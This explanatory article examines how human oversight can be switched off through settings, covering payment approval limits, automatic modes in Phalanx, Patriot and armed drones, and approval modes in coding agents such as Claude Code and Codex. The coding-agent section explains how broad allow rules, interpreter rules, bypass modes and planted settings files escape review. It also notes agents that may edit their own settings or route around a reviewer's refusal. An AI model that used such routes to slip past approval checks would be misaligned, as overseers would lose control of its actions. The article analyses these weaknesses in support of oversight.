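# Human oversight that a software setting can switch off

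## What does it mean for human oversight to depend on a setting?

Human oversight of a machine means that a person can see what the machine is doing or about to do, and can stop it. Organisations promise it for weapons, trading systems, software that takes posts off social networks and, lately, AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by itself, running commands, editing files or sending money. In many of these systems, the machine can act alone but waits for a person because a stored value makes it wait. Anyone who can change that value can end the waiting without rebuilding anything. Such a value is an oversight setting, and it may be a mode, a threshold, a list of exemptions or a time limit.

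*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that engineers build around language models (the "harness"), describes an agent's autonomy as "a configurable parameter of the harness", adjustable by task, tool and company policy. This is good engineering design, but it means that people who were promised a human check can rely on it only as long as the setting requires one.

### The approval gate

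An approval gate is the point in a system where an action waits for a person's answer. Suppose a company uses a software tool to make 10,000 supplier payments a day. A rule compares each payment with a stored limit of 1,000 dollars. If a payment is above the limit, such as 4,200 dollars to a printing firm, the tool holds it and shows it to a clerk with the invoice. The tool sends the money if the clerk approves and cancels the payment if the clerk refuses. On an ordinary day, 400 payments are above the limit, and the tool sends the rest without any clerk seeing them.

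Real gates often have more rules than this. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage gate in which deny rules block some actions, allow rules let others through, and a person decides on the rest. Lengthening the allow list therefore leaves fewer decisions to the person, even if nobody changes the human step itself.

An approval step must also be able to stop the action it covers. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that an approval step may only record a click that could not have changed the action that followed. Jarmak takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work: the person can stop or alter the action, can access the evidence beforehand, is free to decide, and intends to do the job. The approval queue in Jarmak's own system failed this test because missing components let scripts run without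 waiting for approval. Engineers call a safeguard fail-open if the system carries on without it when it breaks, and fail-closed if the system stops.

An experiment with simulated robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) shows how much can depend on the approval gate. The system blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the gate was in place, and let all of them through when it was removed. The design nearly guarantees this result, but it does show that nothing else in the system stopped those requests. The approvals were drawn at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people judge requests.

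### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system needs a person's approval before it may act, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, treats these as neighbouring levels of autonomy. At the lower level, the system prepares an action and executes it once a person explicitly approves. At the higher level, it executes reversible, low-impact actions by itself, within limits that people have authorised beforehand. A person can veto or halt these actions and later audits a sample of them.

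The practical difference is that when the person does nothing, the action does not go ahead if they are in the loop, but does if they are on the loop.

Military usage is a little looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) calls a weapon "human in the loop" if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, a category that includes "fire and forget" missiles. The operator chooses the target but does not decide everything the weapon does afterwards.

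Approval requirements are adjustable because people who get too many requests start clicking yes by reflex, while too few requests can let an irreversible mistake through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that nobody can approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so developers should use performance data to determine when to relax the approval requirements. Relaxing them for a well-tested step is reasonable, but a careless organisation can use the same setting to relax them without adequate testing.

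### Six changes that remove the person

The broadest way to switch off oversight is to change the mode, which governs many kinds of action at once. In an auto-approve mode, actions go ahead without anyone having to approve them. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a documentation page for the coding agent Claude Code, a user can change mode during a session with a keyboard shortcut.

Moving a threshold is less noticeable than turning the gate off, because the gate stays on and still sends some cases for review. In the payment tool, the threshold is an amount of money. In content moderation, it can be a confidence score above which a platform removes a post without a moderator looking at it.

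An exemption takes a whole class of actions out of review. Suppose the payment company adds a rule that suppliers it has paid for more than a year need no approval, and 380 of the 400 daily cases go to such suppliers. The clerk then reviews only 20 cases a day. Exemptions also accumulate, because the approval prompt is a convenient place to offer them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's approval prompt for a command can include an option meaning "yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project.

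A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three options: notify the person again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. If the default is to carry out the proposed action, an unanswered request is treated as approved. A table of automation levels in *A Glance into the Future of Human Computer Interactions* (2011) already includes one at which the user can veto the system's choice for a fixed period, after which that choice stands. Under such a rule, the clerk in the payment company would still get every request, but on a public holiday every payment would go out without an answer. Anthropic designed Claude Code to do the opposite for certain dangerous deletions, which are refused if nobody answers within two minutes. In the payment tool, changing one stored word could be enough to switch between these arrangements.

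Someone can also keep the approval step but replace the person with an automated reviewer, a model or rule that approves or blocks actions in the person's place. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one setting sends approval requests to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is fair, because the limits on what the main agent can reach don't change. But a promise that people will review the agent's actions depends on who the reviewer is. OpenAI reports that sessions with the automated reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode, and that the reviewer still catches many of the actions people would want stopped.

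The last change requires no decision by the user, because a vendor can ship a new default in an update that the user installs. When Anthropic launched the mode in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions, developers had to turn it on themselves, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in that mode by default. Users who had saved a different choice keep it, and the software shows a notice the first time the new default applies. Users who want manual approval are therefore more likely to keep it if they saved that choice than if they relied on the old default.

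### Who can make them

The user is the obvious person to switch off oversight, for example a tired clerk with access to the settings screen. An administrator can prevent this with managed settings, which an organisation imposes on its users' software and which override the users' own. Similarly, in a trading firm, it matters whether traders can raise the limits on their own orders or only a risk manager can. These restrictions stop users from switching off oversight, but an administrator still can.

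The customer is not the only one who can change the setting. Vendors choose the defaults, and some can change settings in software already in use. Anthropic, for example, can turn off Claude Code's auto mode from its own servers, which restores the prompts for human approval.

An intruder could change the setting by stealing an administrator's password or by planting a settings file where the software will read it. To prevent one form of the second attack, Anthropic does not let a settings file that comes with a code project switch on auto mode or the mode that skips permission checks. Otherwise, a stranger could switch on either mode for anyone who opened their project.

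The system itself may also be able to change the setting. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that must refer a contract to the procurement director if it exceeds the agent's "autonomy threshold". The supervising software can lower that threshold when the agent's recent behaviour looks risky. This tightens oversight, but software that can lower the threshold can usually raise it too, unless someone has prevented it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests automatically moving a type of action into the class that needs no approval if users always approve it. An agent might also try to edit its own settings during a task, so Anthropic gives Claude Code's configuration files special protection against the agent's writes in most modes.

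These cases look alike from the outside because a $1,000,000 limit has the same effect whether a thief, a finance director or a software update set it.

### What happens to the promise

Suppose someone raises the payment company's limit from 1,000 dollars to 1,000,000. The next day, only one of the usual 10,000 payments qualifies for review. A clerk would have checked 400 under the old limit, so 399 now go out unchecked, and the reviewed share falls from 4 percent to 0.01 percent. If each check takes three minutes, the change also cuts the daily work from 20 hours to three minutes. Saving that time is enough of a motive to raise the limit, even without any bad intent.

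The company's website has said throughout that "large payments are reviewed by a person". The setting determined what counted as "large", and the sentence is not plainly false, because there was one very large payment and a person did review it. If the company had published the figure of 1,000 dollars, the change would have made the sentence untrue, but a customer reading it would not have known.

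The company can go back on this promise easily and at almost no cost. It can restore the old limit within hours, without dismissing a supplier or breaking a machine. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, cites the economist Thomas Schelling for the idea that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, but a company that can edit its limit at will has not limited its options.

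A company known for breaking its word loses customers, but *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation depends on accurate monitoring, and nobody outside the payment company can see the limit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the party making it will follow through. By that definition, the payment promise can stay credible for years after the company has stopped keeping it.

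The party that made the promise also controls the setting. The leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments are similar. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), they "are revised unilaterally" and erode under competition, since one company's weaker standard gives its rivals a reason to weaken theirs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even when it wants to. That is probably too strong as a general rule, because a company can bind itself in other ways, such as giving someone else part of the control, but it fits the payment tool as it stands.

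### Four properties a promise can have

People who want a stronger promise often ask for a system that nobody can tamper with. They are treating four different properties as one, and the payment tool could have any one of them without the others.

A setting is tamper-resistant if it is difficult to change without authority. Suppose the company stores its limit in a locked device that only the finance director's physical key can open. Clerks and most intruders can no longer change the limit, but the director can still raise it in ten seconds without leaving a record, and no customer will find out.

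A setting is tamper-evident if a change leaves a trace that the person who made it cannot remove. If the company stops using the locked device and has the tool record every change to the limit in an internal log that no employee can edit, any clerk can raise the limit immediately and for free. The company can find out who did it if someone checks the log.

The promise is verifiable if someone outside the company can check whether the company is keeping it. An outside auditor who may read the live limit at any moment can only partly check this, because a clerk could raise the limit at midnight and restore it at six, and an auditor who looks at noon would miss the change. Schemes in which parties inspect each other's program code before dealing with each other have the same problem, because a party can change its code after the inspection.

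A promise is hard to reverse if even those with authority to withdraw it need time, money or other people's consent to do so. The company could build its settings screen so that a higher limit takes effect only after two directors agree and 30 days pass. This would restrain the directors, but not a technician who overwrites the number directly in a poorly protected database and deletes the record of the change. Customers can see neither the rule nor the breach.

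Some proposals try to make a promise both hard to reverse and verifiable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests devices for AI hardware that would let a user commit to rules that even the user could not revoke for a fixed time, and that would confirm the commitment to other parties. Participants could also agree to renew each commitment some time before it ran out. If the payment company fixed its 1,000-dollar limit in this way for a year and agreed to renew after ten months, a customer who saw no renewal would have two months' warning before the limit could change.

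## Can a weapon that needs a human command be switched to fire without one?

Yes, engineers have built several weapons that can be switched this way. For more than forty years, warships and missile batteries have carried defences with two kinds of mode. In one, the system fires only when a person gives the command, and in the other, it fires by itself. A crew can switch between them in seconds. It is often harder to tell whether an armed drone can be switched, because the difference may lie only in the software, and armed forces seldom disclose what their software allows.

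### Modes in air and missile defence

Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, is the last defence of many US and allied warships against incoming missiles. It has two main modes, and changing one selection on a console switches it from manual to automatic. In both modes, it finds objects, calculates which of them threaten the ship, and aims. In manual mode, it then displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator has to press the button (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires once a target meets the stored criteria, while the operator watches and can order it to hold (a human "on the loop").

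The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile battery, works similarly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies what the radar has picked up and proposes a launch, which the operator must order. In automatic mode, it launches unless the operator stops it. Crews can set the mode by type of target, for example by requiring the operator's order to fire at aircraft but letting the computer engage ballistic missiles, which arrive faster and carry nobody. The computer's classification then determines whether a launch needs the operator's order, so a plane that it mistakes for a missile may be fired on without one.

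Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, has more levels of automation. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). Before a threat appears, the crew writes rules about features such as speed, altitude and heading that determine which objects count as threats and how much the computer may do about them. The modes range from one in which a person takes every step to Auto-Special, which launches missiles without a further command. A captain who turns on Auto-Special approves a description of targets in advance rather than each target, though the crew can still block all launches with a physical key.

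Automatic modes exist because an operator may not have time to approve each shot. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second might come over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away, which leaves 83 seconds before impact. A missile flying at 850 metres a second leaves 29 seconds. Once the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, roughly where Phalanx becomes useful, the crew has five seconds to respond to the slower one and less than two to respond to the faster one. An enemy can also fire many missiles at once, in a saturation attack. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each target and twelve missiles arrive within a minute, six get through without being fired on.

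Ships have been hit both when a Phalanx's automatic mode was off and when it was on. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was in standby. In February 1991, the Phalanx on USS *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and hit the battleship.

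### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

The first plane was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot computer had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the plane's identification equipment gave no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. In findings released in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria for classifying an object as such a missile were too broad. It also found that the crew had trained to recognise generic threats more than false alarms, and that the battery lacked the communications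 equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

So a person did order that launch. In the second case, on 2 April, Scharre says a Patriot unit saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" so that they could fire if necessary. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a further command. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

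The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in January 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic, with operators "trained to trust the system's software", and judged that this suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile engaged. The board recommended more operator involvement, supported by changes to the software, displays and training.

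Those changes should be made together, because turning off automatic fire would probably have saved White but not the Tornado's crew. The operators in that case had a veto, but only a wrong label to base it on. Human control also failed to prevent a deadlier mistake in July 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Sailors had reported that the plane was descending towards them, but the Navy's investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown it climbing.

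### Drones that could attack alone

A missile battery's crew can see which mode it is in, and its manuals describe that mode, but an armed drone may have no labelled mode. Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending only on whether its software needs a human command. The same is true of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they dive on a target and explode.

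*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) says that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but armed forces use them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". One possible example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. Outsiders can't tell from these statements how much work it would take to remove that step.

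In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could already find and destroy enemy radars without an operator choosing each one. Radar transmitters are unusually easy for a machine to recognise, but today's developers want drones to pick out vehicles and people. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators still chose the final targets on their screens, but Just Security reports that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal and detonate by themselves.

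There is little evidence that anyone has gone further. A 2021 UN report described a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had selected its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence has called Russia's V2U drone autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, says that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U can probably do more than anyone outside Russia has been able to confirm.

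The usual terms for human control don't help much in answering this. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a description of one system that can run with a person in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". (Out of the loop means that a person can neither approve an attack nor stop it.) DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that "human in the loop" sets no standard for how much the person must understand or decide. Which term applies also depends on how the task is described. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a set distance.

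### The military case for a switch, and the reply

The first reason military planners give for wanting an automatic mode is speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of US homeland air defence, told senators in 2020 that his forces needed to move from having a human in the loop to having a human on the loop, so that machines could make some decisions fast enough to matter. In missile defence, the flight times above support this argument.

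For drones, jamming is the more pressing reason. Most drones depend on a continuous radio link, and an enemy who cuts it can make them useless. CSIS says a typical strike mission needs three to six people for one small drone, and argues that only software can let armed forces use as many drones as they now want. A switch seems like a good compromise because the operator decides while the link holds, and the drone completes the mission if the link fails. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by two legal scholars, predicts that states will take people out of the loop if their survival depends on it.

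Jamming is a poor argument for having a person on the loop. That person needs a working link to veto an attack, just as they would to approve one, so nobody is supervising a drone that switches to automatic attack when its link fails. Its designers have let the enemy remove human oversight by jamming the link. A drone that returns home, or continues only to a target its operator has already chosen, avoids this problem but misses some targets.

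Another objection is the risk of escalation if both sides switch. Altmann warns that two forces with autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before people had time to intervene. *Reentering the Loop* accepts that such weapons are coming but argues that commanders should still have a way to retake control. It cites the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. It also predicts that people will hesitate to overrule a machine that is usually right, so they would need training and encouragement to intervene as well as a button for doing so.

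The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest when the weapon defends a ship or base against objects with nobody aboard and a crew is sitting beside it. The case is much weaker for a drone searching for vehicles in an area where civilians also drive, because there is more time to decide, there are more ways for the drone to be wrong, and nobody is nearby to notice a mistake.

### What US policy requires

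US policy follows part of this distinction. The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, which includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

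Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Just Security notes that US diplomats said in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy when CSIS published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area, the period and the type of target, and then let the weapon attack.

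The main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The review explicitly covers weapons "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes", so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by shipping a weapon with the autonomous mode turned off.

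Several groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

| Exempt weapon | Condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the weapon is intended to act autonomously |
| Defences of bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard | Operator-supervised, against materiel (equipment), to intercept urgent or saturation attacks |
| Defences of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Operator-supervised, against materiel |
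| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons (jammers, for example) | Against materiel only |

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones. Phalanx fits its exemption for defending ships and bases, as does Patriot when it protects a base from missiles. It is less clear whether the exemption covers automatic fire at crewed aircraft, such as the planes Patriot shot down in 2003, because the directive relies on a separate dictionary to define "materiel".

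If engineers add an autonomous mode to a weapon that lacked one, the modified weapon needs senior approval unless it is exempt. A new version of an approved weapon needs senior approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Regional commanders must make sure that nobody uses or alters an exempt weapon without approval in a way that takes it outside the exemption. Changes to how a weapon switches between its operating states may also require retesting the whole system.

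These rules are stricter about building a switch than about using one. Once the reviewers have approved a weapon with both modes, a commander can select the autonomous one within the terms of that approval without going back to them. Whether a weapon with latent abilities needs senior review depends largely on how it is "intended" to be used. If its developers document that the military will use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, it needs no senior review, even if its software could do more. Using those abilities later would need approval, but at that point the safeguard is the commander's compliance with the rules.

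The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four officials who serve as reviewers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The criticism is fair when applied to the review, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but a waiver does not formally remove the requirement of human judgement. It is unclear how much the review has restrained anyone, since a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

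### How much of this binds a later government

The directive is department policy, which a deputy secretary signed and a successor can replace. Even then, the laws of war would still apply, but they contain no settled rule that a person must approve each attack.

The original 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that the weapons would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 revision omits this requirement. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still suggests the same limit, but a definition is easier to dispute than a design requirement. Most commentators saw the revision as a clarification, and Lawfare described it as not very different in substance from the original.

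On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Pentagon may not have met the early September deadline, since its directives website still has the January 2023 text. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce human judgement. Gallego's office published a list of questions to Hegseth, the first of which was about friendly fire.

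In October 2024, a framework accompanying a Biden White House memorandum on AI barred agencies from using AI to remove the person from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Less than two years later, NSPM-11 also rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. Other policies may still keep a person in that decision.

A statute would be harder to undo than the directive, because repeal needs both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. So far Congress has mostly required only notification. The defence act for 2024 obliges the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of changing the directive. In June 2026, a Senate committee went further with a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement and the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's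 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the military keep records of how targets were selected. It would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Otherwise, it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

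Rules also need people to apply them. The draft gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds in the same year. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

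Officials who decide on requests to use counter-drone weapons are under pressure to approve them. In a memo of 5 November 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of such a request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Vincent mentions no similar requirement to record the risks of approving a request. The memo concerns permission to buy and use these weapons, and doesn't order any of them to be switched to an automatic mode.

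### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to set the limit

If a government can rewrite its own rules, its supplier might impose restrictions instead. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using, can be seen as an example. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

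In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that partly autonomous weapons were valuable and that fully autonomous ones might be needed one day. His main objection was that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review. The company told the courts that it could not disable or alter a model already running in the military's systems.

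The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that law and elected governments should set limits on the use of force, and that a commander cannot rely on a tool that a company might withdraw during an operation. NSPM-11 later made the second point general policy by requiring that no company be able to disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

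Both arguments have some force. A restriction that the Pentagon can lift only with the supplier's consent is harder to reverse than one it can edit itself, which is why the Pentagon objected to it. But voters can't remove a supplier's board, and a supplier can drop its own restriction when a contract is large enough. The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor that imposes fewer restrictions. The ban on vendor changes would stop a company from quietly removing a human check as well as from imposing one.

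The court cases concern the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, so they have not settled who is right about autonomous weapons. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

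### The talks in Geneva

An international treaty would prevent any single government or company from lifting the restriction, at least in states that joined the treaty and stayed in it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions there require consensus. By 2024, more than 100 states wanted a binding agreement and ten opposed one, by Altmann's count, and the talks had produced only voluntary guidelines.

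On 21 November 2026, the governments agreed to start developing rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

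A summary that the chair of the expert group wrote in April suggests what such rules might contain. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes its call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would have to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command and within a defined area, be able to deactivate them in time, and ensure that they cannot significantly modify their own mission parameters. That last rule would limit changes made by the weapon itself, but a commander who switches it from one mode to another is part of the chain of command. Unless the experts address that switch directly, governments could disagree about whether the text restricts it.

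Enforcement would be difficult even with clear wording, because a state could load different software after an inspection. Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud have therefore proposed checking records of human control after an attack. Altmann sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle, since armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks.

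## How is human approval switched off in coding agents, and can an employer prevent it?

A coding agent works on a software project by editing files, calling online services and running commands in the shell, the text interface to a computer. A developer can take seconds to turn off its requests for approval, either by switching to another mode or by saving a rule that approves most of what the agent does. Employers can forbid both through managed settings. This ban is fairly effective on computers that the employer administers. But by default, an agent may start work before it has received those settings, and a developer who controls the machine can remove them.

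### The modes

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot (GitHub is Microsoft's code-hosting company) offer similar approval options under different names. Anthropic documents Claude Code's modes, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes how Codex and Copilot work inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

| Who approves an action | Claude Code | Codex in VS Code | Copilot in VS Code |
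|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Manual mode | Default Permissions | Manual permissions |
| A rule | Saved allow rules; a mode that accepts file edits | Default Permissions, for routine work inside the project | Saved approvals for commands, websites and files |
| An automated reviewer | Auto mode | Auto-Review | Assisted permissions |
| Nobody | Bypass permissions | Full Access | Allow all; Autopilot |

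Even in the first row, the developer doesn't approve every action. Claude Code's Manual mode runs commands without asking if it recognises them as read-only. Codex does more without asking. Under Default Permissions, it edits project files and runs routine local commands, and it asks only before it uses the internet or reaches outside the project.

If Copilot's automated reviewer doesn't approve a request, the developer decides. In Claude Code, a refusal goes back to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the task. The developer gets a notification, but Claude Code returns to asking for approval only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, so its users don't decide most of the doubtful cases themselves.

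Some settings have misleading names. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode is among its strictest, because it refuses every action that would otherwise need the user's approval. Autopilot approves every tool call, although Microsoft classes it as a way of working rather than a permission level. In VS Code's separate window for agents, giving an agent its own working copy of the project always turns on "Allow all" as well.

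Claude Code's bypass mode is fairly hard to enter by accident. A developer must enable it when starting the program and, the first time, accept responsibility in a warning dialog. Deny rules still block actions in this mode, and the program still asks before certain dangerous deletions, although since version 2.1.311 a developer can turn off that prompt too. Auto mode is much easier to enter. A developer who is tired of approval prompts can switch to it from one of them, because the prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

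When Copilot works on GitHub's servers, the code repository's administrators decide whether a person must approve automated workflows before they run on the agent's code. In March, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators skip this approval, because waiting for a person delays the tests (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub kept approval as the default because the workflows may have access to secrets and access tokens.

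### A rule that approves nearly everything

When the agent proposes a shell command in Manual mode, Claude Code checks it against the developer's deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. If no rule matches and the command does more than read, Claude Code prompts the developer for approval. A narrow allow rule, such as one for the command that runs a project's tests, removes a prompt that few people would miss. But a developer can also write an allow rule consisting only of the shell tool's name, which matches every command, and the status bar will still show "manual mode on".

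With that rule in place, the developer has very little left to approve. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that a shell command in Copilot can do anything the user's account can do, including installing packages, deleting files and publishing code. Claude Code still prompts in a few cases, such as the most dangerous deletions it recognises, and any ask rules that the developer has written still apply.

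A rule that allows every Python command permits more than it appears to. Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions someone writes for it. Here the agent writes the instructions, so its script can delete the same files as a command that would have needed approval. If an agent runs 100 commands in a session and 60 of them are Python scripts, the developer still gets 40 prompts and seems to be supervising the work, but those prompts don't limit what the agent can do through Python.

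A developer can also create a broad rule by answering a prompt. GitHub says that in the command-line version of Copilot, a developer who approves one delete command for the rest of the session lets the agent run any other delete command without asking. In VS Code, Copilot now offers narrower rules, saving either the exact command or its opening words.

Anthropic's auto mode suspends the broadest rules, because they would let commands skip the automated reviewer, and restores them when the developer leaves the mode. As a result, a developer with a rule allowing every shell command has less supervision in Manual mode, where most risky commands run without review, than in auto mode, where a model reviews them.

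### How many developers have switched approval off

In a study from early 2026, Anthropic found that new users used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. The two sets of figures can't be used to show a trend, because the study separated new users from experienced ones, while the 25 percent figure pools all users and counts only sessions that began with approvals off.

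The allow rules may matter more than bypass mode because they are harder to notice. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command outright and another 43 percent have rules for interpreters, which it considers essentially equivalent. If both are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had written one that approves almost anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24 percent of all users had such a rule. The share was growing by roughly a percentage point a week.

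According to the same post, 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This higher figure is less informative because many of those clicks probably saved rules for harmless commands. All of these numbers come from a company arguing for a new default, and outsiders can't check them. Still, given these numbers, it's hard to assume that a person is approving the commands in a Manual mode session.

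### The default that changed in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. This change moved small companies on the Team plan from human approval to an automated reviewer without their administrators choosing it.

The new default did not apply to people who had set their own starting mode, or to teams whose administrator had set one in managed settings. It also did not yet apply to Enterprise customers or anyone using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic planned to extend it to them the following month, to give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the automated reviewer's work, which removed a small financial reason to prefer Manual mode.

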